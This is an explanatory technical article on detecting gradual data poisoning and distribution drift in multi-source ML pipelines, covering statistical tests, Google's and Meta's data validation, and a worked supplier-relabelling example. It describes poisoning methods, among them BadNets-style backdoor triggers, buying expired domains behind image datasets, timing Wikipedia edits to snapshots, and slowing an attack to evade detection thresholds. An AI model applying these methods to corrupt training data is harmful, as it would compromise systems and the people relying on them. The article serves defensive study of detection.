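# Detecting gradual data poisoning and drift across multiple data sources

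## Sources, partitions, drift, faults and poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that a machine-learning system will learn from. Drift is a change over time in the distribution that produces the data, whatever its cause. Operators have to watch for both when a system takes in fresh data from many suppliers, since nobody can read every item and any supplier can break, change its practices or come under someone else's control. Operators can compare a supplier's data with its own past data, with a small set of items that somebody has checked, or with data from the other suppliers. Slow change is hard to detect because this week's data looks almost exactly like last week's.

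A *source* is anything that supplies data to a pipeline, such as a company, a website, a sensor, an annotator (a person who labels data) or a client device like a phone. The pipeline is the software that collects, cleans and stores the data, then passes it to a model.

### Two uses of the same data

The first use is training. Someone labels the items that come in from the sources, and the operator pools them and fits a model to them. Some weeks later the operator repeats this with newer items to keep the model current. This retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists three real-world poisoning cases, against Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In all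 three, the attackers relied on the system continuing to learn from new data.

The second use is monitoring a model in service. Its operator tracks its inputs, its predictions and, where possible, its error rate. Measuring the error rate requires true labels, which can arrive late. A lender, for example, finds out whether a borrower defaults months after granting the loan. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) calls this wait the verification delay. When it is long, operators rely on the inputs and predictions, and assume that a shift in either may indicate a problem.

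The two uses often share data. Labelled items used to check the model this month go into next month's training set, so a corrupt source can damage both the model and the figures the operator would use to notice the damage.

Operators know far less about the open web than about most other sources. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, describes several ways attackers can alter web data. Some large image collections, such as LAION-2B, link to pictures on other people's websites. When one of those domains expires, anyone can buy it and replace what it hosts. Citing research from 2023, the agencies estimate that buying enough domains for effective poisoning would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for the collection COYO-700M. Wikipedia is vulnerable because it publishes snapshots twice a month at known times,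 so an attacker who edits pages just before a snapshot can get the edits into it before anyone reverts them. According to the same research, up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is open to this attack.

### Partitions and references

A *partition* is a subset of the data chosen for comparison. The obvious way to partition data is by source, grouping everything from one supplier. A partition by time might contain everything from the first week of March. Provenance, the record of where an item came from and what happened to it on the way, allows partitions that span suppliers, such as all items that went through version 2 of a labelling tool. Organisations often store training data in a single place (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). Once items from many suppliers are stored together, only the provenance record shows which supplier each item came from. Random partitions are useful as a baseline. Two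 random halves of one data set differ only by chance, so comparing them shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

The *reference* is the data an operator compares a partition against. It can be the source's own past data, usually called a *baseline*, which either stays fixed or moves forward with time. It can also be a trusted sample, which is a small data set that the operator has checked or collected itself, or data from the other sources. These choices assume, respectively, that the past data was clean, that the trusted sample resembles what the sources should deliver, and that most of the other sources are honest. For web-crawled data, which no curator vouches for, NSA and its partners recommend comparing against other sources. For example, a developer could accept an image with its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have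 to corrupt many of them.

The detector usually summarizes the difference between reference and current data in one number, called a test statistic, and raises an alarm if that number passes a threshold (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026).

### Kinds of drift

In labelled data each item has an input X (the text of a message, the readings of a sensor) and a label y. Drift between two times t and u means that the joint distribution differs, P_t(X, y) ≠ P_u(X, y). The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

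P(X, y) = P(X) · P(y | X) = P(y) · P(X | y)

and the common kinds of drift correspond to the factors that move.

Drift in the inputs is a change in P(X). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic data while the make-up of its customer base slowly changes. Drift in the label frequencies is a change in P(y). For example, a clinic sees more flu during flu season, though flu patients have the same symptoms as before. Drift in the relation between inputs and labels is a change in P(y | X). Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of a model that predicts illness from symptoms when a new strain appears and the same symptoms now indicate a different disease.

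These kinds of drift overlap. When flu becomes more common, more patients have a fever, which is a change in the inputs, and a patient with a fever is more likely to have flu, which is a change in the relation. The relation can also change while the inputs stay the same. Cerqueira and colleagues simulated this by giving every item of one class a different label after a certain point, without changing the features. ABCD(X), which uses only the features, had an average rank of 13.1 among 14 detectors. When they instead scrambled the order of the features, it ranked first on every data set.

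The right response also depends on the kind of drift. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, argues that operators should retrain when the relation has changed, but reweight the old data or collect more when only the inputs have changed. Retraining in the second case wastes labels and can make the model's stated confidence less accurate.

Terms vary widely between authors. A change in the inputs is also called "covariate shift", "virtual drift" or "data drift", and a change in the relation between inputs and outputs is called "real drift" or "concept drift". *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a standard review, uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, while *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) mentions that some authors use the term only for slow changes.

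Drift also differs in how it unfolds. Cerqueira and colleagues give each drift a start d_s, an end d_e and a width w = d_e − d_s. Sudden drift has width zero; Khan and Sadaoui cite the change in consumer behaviour when COVID-19 arrived. In gradual drift the old and new distributions coexist, and a growing share of items comes from the new one. In the simulations of Cerqueira and colleagues, the probability that an item at time t comes from the new distribution is (t − d_s)/w, which rises linearly from 0 to 1. In incremental drift the whole distribution shifts slowly, without such a mixture, as when a climate warms. Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, as holiday shopping does every December. A baseline from the summer will then produce an alarm each winter unless the operator accounts for the season.

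Gradual and incremental drift can be hard to tell apart in practice, and some researchers treat one as a variant of the other. *Gradual poisoning*, in the broad sense, is poisoning that an attacker spreads over time so that each step looks like normal variation. The term covers both patterns.

### Faults, poisoning and what an attacker wants

A *fault* is unintended corruption, such as when a sensor fails or an upstream software update causes distances to arrive in kilometres when the model expects miles. *Poisoning* is deliberate corruption. Both can show up as drift, because drift describes a change in the data, while faults and poisoning are possible causes of that change. An operator can measure drift directly but has to infer its cause.

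Poisoning attacks with different goals leave very different traces. An attacker who wants to cause general damage tries to make the model fail so often that people stop using it. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early example in which attackers added spam containing many words typical of legitimate mail to the training data of spam filters, and the filters began to block legitimate mail. Such an attack worsens the ordinary performance figures, so an operator who monitors them can usually detect it.

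A targeted attack aims to change the model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs, such as one company's invoices, and leave the rest unchanged. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) calls these attacks insidious because overall performance hardly suffers. A *backdoor* is learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 experiment that introduced the idea, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a chosen class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class and handled other images normally. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, whereas *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists them separately. The separate listing is more useful for detection, because a backdoored model will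 score well on a test set of any size if the set doesn't contain the trigger.

Defenders can try to find the bad data or train in a way that tolerates it. Vassilev and colleagues call the first approach data sanitization and the second robust training. One early sanitization method adds a training item, checks whether the model's accuracy falls, and discards the item if it does. A simple form of robust training fits several models and lets them vote, in the hope that the poison affects only a few of them. Robust training is appealing because it can work without anyone learning which items were bad, but in a pipeline with many sources, this means the corrupt supplier keeps delivering data. It also doesn't correct the monitoring figures if they are based on that supplier's labels. Sanitization does help identify the corrupt supplier, but it relies on poisoned items looking different from normal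 ones, and an attacker can try to make them look the same.

### False alarms and detection delay

A detector's performance over time can be measured by its false alarms, its detection delay and the share of changes it misses. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. *Detection delay* is the time, or the amount of data, between the start of a change and the alarm. A detector that waits for more data makes fewer mistakes but reports changes later. The share of missed changes is needed alongside the other two measures because a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses every change.

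Cerqueira and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it falls within a set window around the drift. For gradual drift, the window runs from the start of the transition until a fixed number of items after its end. This is reasonable for comparing methods across data sets, but it is generous when the drift is an attack, because a detector can get full credit for an alarm raised after the transition is complete and the model has learned from every poisoned item in it. Most of the 14 detectors still did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift, including the two best, SEED and STEPD, which did notably worse. The researchers first shuffled the seven real data sets to remove any existing drift, which also removed the seasonal and other recurring patterns that would make detection harder in real streams.

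Whether an alarm is false depends on what the operator wants to detect. If customers change their behaviour in December, a drift alarm that month is correct. But if the operator installed the detector to catch poisoning, the same alarm is false, and someone has to spend time investigating it to find that out.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

Governments have published advice on telling drift from poisoning. *AI Data Security* (22 May 2025) comes from the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. Its table of the AI lifecycle lists malicious modification from data collection onwards, but drift only in the last two stages, when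 the system is in use.

NSA and its partners call it crucial to distinguish drift from poisoning. As a rule of thumb, they consider drift more likely when monitoring finds slow, gradual changes, and an attack more likely when the changes are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions", because attackers often want to affect a model quickly and strongly.

The agencies' rule may well be right about what is common, and they say only "more likely". But they give no figures for it, and one of their own examples doesn't fit. They list a switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, yet it would change the data all at once. The bigger problem is with slow changes. An attacker who knows the rule has a strong reason to go slowly, and anyone applying the rule would then classify the attack as natural change. The split by lifecycle stage also blurs in a system that retrains, because data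 from operation becomes training data for the next round.

### Five suppliers

For example, a company might buy labelled messages for its spam filter from five suppliers, A to E. Each supplier delivers 2,000 messages a week, of which 10% are labelled "spam", the positive label. The company retrains the filter on the pooled messages and uses the same labels to check its performance. Then supplier C's positive rate begins to climb by 0.2 percentage points a week, to 10.2%, then 10.4%, and so on, while the other four suppliers' rates stay at 10%.

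There may be a bug. For example, C may have bought new labelling software that mistakes newsletters for spam, and may be moving a few more of its staff onto it each week. Or C's customers may be getting more spam. Or someone with access to C's labels may be marking a competitor's legitimate messages as spam, a few more every week, so that the filter will learn to block them.

If the spam is real, the messages should change along with the labels. With the bug or the relabelling attack, the messages stay the same and only the relation between message and label changes. Checking whether the messages changed can't rule out an attack, though, because an attacker could leave the labels alone and feed C extra messages that really are spam. The check also can't separate the bug from the relabelling attack, which differs in that a person chose which messages to mislabel.

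The joint guidance's rule of thumb classes all of these as probable drift because they are slow. One of the remedies for drift that NSA and its partners list is regular retraining on the latest data. That is good advice if C's customers are in fact getting more spam, but if someone is tampering with C's labels, each round of retraining trains the filter on more of the false labels.

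## Measuring how far two partitions differ

A *two-sample test* assesses whether two samples come from the same distribution. The operator computes a test statistic, such as the difference between the two partitions' averages, and works out how often chance would produce a value at least that large if both partitions came from the same distribution. That frequency is the p-value. An operator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm flags a difference when the p-value is at or below 0.05. The choice of statistic determines which changes the test can detect.

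### Summary statistics

The simplest choice is the difference between two means. If a feature has means m_A and m_B in the two partitions, standard deviations s_A and s_B, and n_A and n_B items, then

z = (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

gives the difference in units of its typical chance variation. A z beyond 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The same formula covers the share of missing values, which is the mean of a column that holds 1 where a value is missing and 0 elsewhere. Operators also count distinct values. This count collapses if, say, a software update replaces every city name with a default. It also grows with the amount of data, so the two samples should be the same size.

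These statistics catch many faults with little computation. A switch from miles to kilometres multiplies the average distance by 1.6, and a dead sensor raises the share of missing values. In *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice*, Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris (2025) examined seven open-source data-quality tools. Six had built-in checks for missing values, four for simple descriptive statistics and three for distinct values. But if half of a supplier's messages get shorter and the other half get longer, the average length can stay the same.

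### One feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of one numeric feature. Let F_A(v) be the share of items in A with a value of at most v. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = sup_v |F_A(v) − F_B(v)|

For partitions of 2,000 and 8,000 items, a single test at the 5% level needs a D of about 0.034, which means that the share of messages up to some length must differ by about 3.4 percentage points between the partitions. The KS test would catch a change in which some messages became shorter and others longer. For categories such as languages, the chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those expected if both partitions had the same mix.

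Neither test can detect a change in how features relate to each other. Suppose long messages usually contain links in partition A, but short messages usually contain them in partition B. If both partitions have the same distribution of lengths and the same share of messages with links, any test that looks at one feature at a time will find no difference.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features together. It uses a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two items are. The common Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), gives 1 for identical items and almost 0 for distant ones. MMD compares the average similarity within each partition with the average similarity between them:

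MMD²(A, B) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are independent items from A, and b and b′ are independent items from B. If the partitions have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero. According to *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), MMD with a Gaussian kernel behaves as a metric, so it is zero only if the distributions are equal. To get a p-value, the operator shuffles the items between the partitions a few hundred times and recomputes MMD each time. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original.

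MMD can in principle detect any difference between two partitions, given enough data, but the amount it needs can grow quickly with the number of features. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) describes this problem. The result also depends on σ, which many operators set from the median distance between items. Because MMD compares every pair of items, ten times as much data takes a hundred times as long. A common approximation, random Fourier features, turns each item into a few hundred numbers and compares the averages of the two partitions, so computing time grows only in proportion to the amount of data.

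### A classifier that tells the partitions apart

An operator can also train a classifier to predict which partition an item came from. The operator pools the items, labels each with its partition, trains the classifier on one part of the pool and measures its accuracy on the rest. If two equally large partitions have the same distribution, the number of correct predictions on n held-out items follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. With 1,000 held-out items, accuracy above roughly 53% is therefore evidence of a difference. The threshold is higher when the partitions differ in size. For example, a classifier comparing supplier C with the other four could reach 80% accuracy by always predicting "not C".

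The classifier also ranks the items by how typical they are of one partition, so an investigator knows which to examine first. However, it can find only the differences that its type of model can learn from the training data, and training it leaves fewer items for the test.

### Comparisons of the tests

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested these methods on two collections of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). They left the reference images alone and altered the others by adding noise, transforming the pictures, removing images of a single class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images and gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 for MMD because of the computation it requires. Most of the methods first compressed each image, typically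 to 32 numbers. The best approach instead ran two-sample tests on the outputs of a classifier already trained to label the images.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that compression reduces many different images to the same short list of numbers, so someone could change the images without changing the numbers. They thought this was unlikely to happen by accident, and they don't offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

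Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of the experiment and got similar figures. The tests needed larger samples when a smaller share of the images was altered. When every image had added noise, KS tests on the individual pixels typically needed 50 images. They needed 200 when half of the images had noise, and 10,000 when a tenth did. When a tenth of the images were rotated, moved or zoomed, no test typically detected the change at any sample size. Gradual poisoning is therefore harder to detect at first, because it starts with a small share of altered items.

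A broader study, *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets* (Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert, 2026), tested 36 methods on simulated data with 2 to 50 features and 50 to 1,000 items in total, and found no single best method. A method based on distances between items came close to the best in almost 70% of the scenarios, more than any other method, and a combination of four methods did so in 90%. Classifier tests mostly ranked low and took more computing time, though a random forest was recommended for detecting shifts in the mean with 50 features and 1,000 items split evenly between the two datasets. Samples this small probably put classifiers at a disadvantage, so the ranking may not hold for a supplier that delivers millions of items.

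Stolte and colleagues also complain that most earlier comparisons appeared in papers proposing a new method. *ASK-NN* (2026) is a more recent example. In its simulations, MMD was among the strongest tests for a shift in the mean, but the paper's own new test did best for a shift in the variance.

### Discrepancy

All of these tests measure whether the data differ. An operator who trains models also wants to know whether the difference would matter to a model. *Discrepancy* is the largest difference in average loss that any model of a given class shows between two data sets. The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. If H is the class of models and L_A(h) is the average loss of model h on A, then

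d_H(A, B) = sup over h in H of |L_A(h) − L_B(h)|

A short calculation shows what this guarantees. Suppose the discrepancy is d, h is the model in the class with the lowest loss on A, and g is the one with the lowest loss on B. Then

L_B(h) ≤ L_A(h) + d ≤ L_A(g) + d ≤ L_B(g) + 2d

The outer steps follow from the definition of discrepancy, and the middle step holds because h is the best model on A. So training on A instead of B raises the average loss on B by at most 2d. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) prove a version for several sources and finite samples, with the same 2d term plus terms that allow for chance. They use it to decide how much weight a learner should give each source. They argue that most standard distances between distributions offer no such guarantee and are too strict, because these distances do not take the learning task into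 account.

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines MMD as the largest value of E_A[f] − E_B[f] over all functions f in a set determined by the kernel. Discrepancy is also the largest difference in averages, but only over the losses of models the operator might train. Suppose a supplier changes the format of its message numbers. A KS test on the numbers, an MMD test that includes them, or a classifier could raise an alarm, but the discrepancy is zero if none of the models in H uses the message number.

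With two possible labels, an operator can estimate discrepancy by ordinary training. Suppose a model errs on a share e_A of partition A and e_B of partition B. If the operator reverses B's labels, the model's error on B becomes 1 − e_B. Training a model on A's real labels and B's reversed labels, with equal weight on each partition, therefore minimises e_A + (1 − e_B), which is the same as maximising e_B − e_A. The operator repeats this with the roles swapped and takes the larger gap. A very flexible model can memorise both sets of labels, which makes the estimate large even for two random halves of the same data. Comparing the estimate for A and B with the estimate for random halves shows how much of it comes from a difference between the partitions.

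### The same inputs with different labels

Two partitions can differ even when each column has the same distribution in both. For example, half of the messages in each partition might contain a link, and half might be labeled "spam". In partition A the spam messages are the ones with a link, while in partition B they are the ones without. A measure that compares one column at a time would be zero here, but a measure that compares the columns jointly would not.

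| Measure | Link only | Link and label |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 0 |
| Largest KS statistic on one column | 0 | 0 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a decision tree that splits on both columns | 50% | 100% |
| Discrepancy, if H includes "link means spam" | needs labels | 1 |

Any test that uses only the inputs misses this difference, because the inputs haven't changed. Adding the label as an extra column lets MMD detect it, but doesn't help the KS test or the linear classifier, because the difference is in how the two columns combine. Discrepancy is at its maximum, since the rule "link means spam" is always right on A and always wrong on B.

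Pullu and colleagues tested this situation on 20 simulated data streams in five families, in which the inputs stay the same but the rule for the labels changes. They gave the tests both the inputs and the labels. MMD and tests on random combinations of the columns detected the change in all five families, while KS tests on single columns detected nothing in two of them. The researchers warn that MMD may have been reacting partly to a change in the share of each label, and that ruling this out would require further experiments. This explanation is less likely in the two families where the KS tests failed, because the test on the label column also found nothing there.

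Stolte and colleagues got much worse results for changes of this type. They compared only methods designed for labelled data, and none did well, especially when the rule merely reversed direction or weakened. Their samples had at most 1,000 items, whereas Pullu and colleagues used windows of 5,000 or whole halves of a stream, so sample size may explain part of the difference.

A small change can go undetected even in a large sample. Pullu and colleagues also attached artificial labels to 137.5 million rows of data from the Turkish e-commerce company Trendyol and changed the labelling rule partway through. By their formula, the strong version of the change flipped about 26% of the labels once it was complete, and the weak version about 1.4%. A fast approximation of MMD flagged 80.4% of the changed segments in the strong version and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. In the weak version it flagged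 none of the changed segments, even though each contained about 2.75 million rows. The relabelling at supplier C reaches 3% of its messages in week 15, which puts it between the weak and strong versions.

The KS tests in the same experiment raised an alarm on every segment, whether or not it had changed. Two columns held identification numbers, which differed between the reference and the segments because they came from different parts of the data. This produced a gap of about 0.20, which hid the real gap of about 0.06 in the label column. Pullu and colleagues haven't established whether the columns or the uneven sampling caused the problem, but they suggest removing the columns or sampling the reference and the segments in the same way.

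### Supplier C in week 15

In week 15 supplier C labels 13% of its 2,000 messages as spam, while the other four together label 10% of 8,000. For a share p, the variance is p(1 − p), so

z = (0.13 − 0.10) / √(0.13 × 0.87/2,000 + 0.10 × 0.90/8,000) ≈ 3.6

Chance would produce a gap this large about three times in 10,000. This is strong evidence if the operator ran only this test, but weaker if they ran many others.

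The operator compares each of the five suppliers with the rest. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm would be about 23%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests. It works even when the tests aren't independent, as here, where C's extra spam labels are part of the reference for the other four suppliers. With five tests, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.01, which means a z beyond about 2.6, and C's z is well beyond that.

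Now suppose the operator monitors 200 features for each supplier, which makes 1,000 tests a week. Without a correction, about 50 of them would raise false alarms every week. With a correction, z has to exceed about 4.1, so C's z of 3.6 no longer raises an alarm, even though its labels are the same. At its steady rate of increase, C would typically pass the threshold for five tests in week 11 and the threshold for 1,000 tests in week 17. During those six weeks, it delivers more than 300 extra spam labels.

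Monitoring more features therefore makes a change in any one of them harder to detect. One remedy is to decide in advance which tests matter most and give them a larger share of the 5%. If the operator reserves half of it for the five label rates, their threshold is about 2.8, which C exceeds. The threshold for the other 995 tests rises only slightly, from about 4.1 to 4.2. Another remedy is to run one MMD test on all features together, but a change in a single column is then easy to miss among the other 199. Both remedies cover only one week. Repeating the tests every week adds chances for a false alarm, which methods that accumulate evidence over time must account for.

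### Significance and harm

When a p-value is small, the difference is probably real, but it may not be large or harmful. If C delivered 2 million messages and the other suppliers 8 million, a difference of 0.1 percentage points would be significant even at the threshold for 1,000 tests, though it might have no practical effect on the filter.

Small differences can also do damage. By week 15, C has delivered about 480 extra spam labels among the 150,000 messages from all suppliers, or 0.3%. If these labels are false, they will hardly change the filter when spread over random messages, but they could be enough to make it block a competitor if they all concern that company. Discrepancy doesn't show how much damage the labels do either. If C's messages are like everyone else's and 3% of them have false labels, no model's average error rate can differ by more than 3 percentage points between C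 and the others, however badly one company is affected.

The size of a shift is a poor guide to harm for data faults as well. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that losing a group of columns may have little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating one feature can damage it badly. They also show why estimating the harm requires knowing the cause. Using data from a music service, they tried to estimate, without new labels, how well a model predicted which customers would leave. One method reweights old labelled data to resemble the new data. When customers really had become less active, its estimate of the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, was off by 0.01 on average. When a software fault had recorded half of the customers as inactive, the estimate was off by 0.16, worse than assuming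 that nothing had changed.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a more direct check, which needs a few correct labels. The operator takes the items that the classifier ranks as most typical of the new data, has someone label them, and measures the model's accuracy on them. For supplier C, the classifier would need to take both messages and labels as input to pick out the kinds of message that C labels differently from the other four. A person can then read a few dozen of these messages and judge whether they are spam.

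## Comparing a source with its own past

An operator may not have a trusted sample for every source, but it usually has last week's data. Many automatic checks therefore compare the newest partition, typically one day of data, with a baseline of earlier partitions to find faults before a model trains on the data.

### The Google outage

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google checks the data its models learn from. Its main example is a real outage, which Colyer recounts in a summary of the same title. A model was trained each day on the previous day's queries and their labels. One of its features came from a call to another system. That call began to fail for some queries and returned −1, an error code. The feature was a whole number and −1 was a valid value, so nothing looked wrong. The model first received the wrong values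 as inputs. These then became training data, and after learning from them the model performed worse on the affected kind of query.

The team that ran the model didn't run the system that produced the feature. The only sign the team had was that −1 had become more common in part of the data.

Testing each new model before release often doesn't catch this kind of fault. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, point out that the test items usually come from the same days as the training items and are probably corrupt in the same way, so the model passes. Repairing the source can then cause a second drop in performance. For example, if an app update breaks the sound, models retrained on the broken audio features do badly again when the correct values return.

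Google's system compares the data used for training with the data that the model receives in service. It measures the largest change in the frequency of any single value v:

max_v |P_service(v) − P_training(v)|

Colyer explains that product teams struggled to set thresholds for more abstract measures but could easily decide to allow, say, a change of one percentage point in each value's share. The alarm also identifies the value that changed most, which in the outage would have been −1. However, a fault can move half of the items to wrong values without triggering the alarm if no single value's share changes by more than one percentage point.

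### Partition summarization

Shankar and colleagues, who built a checking system at Meta, use *partition summarization*. They store a few statistics for each feature on each day, then compare today's statistics with those of many individual past days. Comparing the raw data from all those days would be impractical, because a single day of Meta's data can take up several petabytes. The system uses many past days because a comparison with only the day before makes every weekend look like a fault, and a single average of the whole past hides the difference between weekdays and weekends.

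Let Q(t) be one statistic on day t, such as completeness, the share of values that aren't missing. The baseline is its average over the last seven days:

Q̄(t) = [Q(t−1) + … + Q(t−7)] / 7

z(t) = (Q(t) − Q̄(t)) / σ(t)

Here σ(t) is the standard deviation of the same seven values, so z measures today's change relative to the source's usual day-to-day variation. The z used earlier for supplier C measured a gap relative to the variation expected from chance alone.

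If a feature's completeness has averaged 95% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a drop to 85% gives a z of −10. An older rule at Meta would have missed this drop because it notified engineers only when completeness fell by more than 30%. Even so, it produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. With tens of thousands of features, some are almost always broken, and most of them hardly matter to the model.

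Shankar and colleagues also tried two-sample tests on each feature. The KS test raised too many false alarms, which they blame on its sensitivity to a few outliers. That explanation doesn't fit the standard KS statistic, since replacing 1% of the values can't move it by more than 0.01. It may fit their own version, which works from 99 percentiles of each feature. The Wasserstein-1 distance, the total area between the two cumulative curves, did better, but getting p-values for it took too much computation for their largest data sets.

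### How GATE works

GATE, the method that Shankar and colleagues developed, starts with six statistics per feature:

- completeness
- the mean
- the standard deviation
- the number of distinct values
- the share of items with the most common value
- the Wasserstein-1 distance from the previous day

GATE turns each statistic into a z-score and drops the sign. A data set with 20,000 features therefore has 120,000 numbers per day.

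Many of these numbers repeat the same information. For example, an app may record separately whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds. If the video player breaks, all three features change, and a system that checks them one by one raises three alarms for one fault. GATE uses about a month of stored summaries to find which features tend to change together, then groups them by *spectral clustering*, which divides a network into closely connected parts. It then averages the z-scores within each group. With v groups, each day's summary vector has 6v numbers.

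GATE next measures the distance between today's vector and the vector of each earlier day. It excludes past days known to be anomalous, keeps a set fraction of the remaining days, choosing the closest, and averages their distances to get a score. An ordinary Sunday gets a low score if it resembles earlier Sundays, even if it is very different from a Friday. GATE raises an alarm if the score is unusually high compared with recent scores. An engineer can then see which groups, and which features within them, have the largest z-scores.

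In Meta's design, a newly trained model replaces the current one only if it does well enough on held-out data and GATE finds no problem with the training data. Otherwise, the current model stays in service while an engineer investigates.

Averaging reduces false alarms but also makes a single broken feature harder to detect. If the absolute z-score of a normal feature averages about 0.8, one feature with a z-score of 15 in a group of 100 raises the group's average only to about 0.94. Shankar and colleagues write that an engineering bug typically breaks a single feature. GATE is better suited to bugs that spread through related features, as in the video example.

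According to GATE's *How it Works* page, the open-source version replaces the standard deviation with the median and the Wasserstein-1 distance with the 95th percentile, and it groups columns only if there are more than ten. It flags a day whose distance is in the 90th percentile of distances, so it would flag roughly one day in ten even if nothing ever changed.

### The Instagram case study

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram data sets with at least 20,000 features each. The models predicted whether a user would click on recommended media. One data set covers 5 June to 5 July 2022 and the other covers 15 July to 15 August, according to the peer-reviewed version, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023).

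The researchers counted a day as bad if the model's loss rose too far above its seven-day average, if its predicted probabilities were too far off, or if clicks fell too far below their seven-day average. They used three levels of severity. Between 17% and 33% of days were bad in the June data set, and between 44% and 59% in the July one.

The baseline method, by Redyuk and colleagues, also compares each day's statistics with those of similar past days. But it doesn't measure a change against the feature's recent variation, and it gives every feature equal weight. The main metric was precision at 90% recall, which is the share of alarms that were correct when the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the bad days.

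| Data set | Precision at 90% recall, relative to baseline | Average precision over all thresholds, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| June | 2.9 times | 2.3 times |
| July | 1.3 times | 0.9 times |

The two precision gains average to the 2.1-fold improvement the paper reports. The maximum possible gain was lower in July, when 59% of days were bad. An alarm every day would have been right 59% of the time, and even a perfect detector would have been only 1.7 times as precise.

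These figures come from very few failures. At the strictest level, the June data set had about five bad days, so a detector had to find all five to reach 90% recall. With six alarms its precision would be 83%, and with seven it would be 71%. The Wasserstein-1 test matched GATE at that level. The researchers also calculated the threshold for 90% recall from the known outcomes, which an operator wouldn't have in advance.

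GATE also helped engineers diagnose a drop in one model's performance after they had spent several days without finding the cause. Most of the model's more than 10,000 features had at least one unusual statistic. Many features in the group that GATE ranked as most anomalous concerned audio, which led the engineers to a sound-related bug.

### Stale models and broken models

Each alarm that holds back a new model leaves an older one in service. If this happens too often, the model no longer fits how users behave, but a system that raises too few alarms lets broken models reach users. Meta's engineers told Shankar and colleagues that a system had to catch most failures to be useful, but they also ignored systems with too many false alarms.

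The threshold for holding back a new model depends on the loss S from keeping the old model for another day, whatever the state of the new data, and the loss B from releasing a broken model. If the new model has probability p of being broken, holding it back is worthwhile when pB > S, or p > S/B. If B is ten times S, the operator should hold back any model with more than a 10% chance of being broken, and most of those alarms may well be false. S grows with each consecutive day of delay, so holding a model back on the tenth day requires stronger evidence than on the first. GATE's score isn't a probability, so an operator can't use it directly as p.

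### Unity's loss

In May 2022 Unity, which makes software for developing video games and sells advertising in them, reported that it had lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in "bad data from a large customer" (*Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks*, 2022). A separate fault in its platform had made Audience Pinpointer, its ad-targeting tool, less accurate.

Unity estimated the total impact at about $110 million for 2022. That figure covers both problems and the delay of new products while Unity's teams worked on repairs. Unity didn't say how much each contributed, what was wrong with the customer's data, or whether anyone had corrupted it on purpose.

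The recovery was slow because Unity had to rebuild the data, then retrain and improve the models, and then wait for advertisers to increase their spending. It expected about 60% of the impact in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. It also began installing monitoring, alert and recovery systems. Investors sued over Audience Pinpointer in July 2022, and a court dismissed the case, with a final judgment around 14 April 2025, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

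### Real change or faulty data

GATE detects unusual days but doesn't distinguish changes in customers from errors in how the pipeline recorded them. Leest and colleagues showed that a method built for changes in customers can misjudge a model's performance after a software fault. They propose counterfactual model testing to handle customer changes and software faults together.

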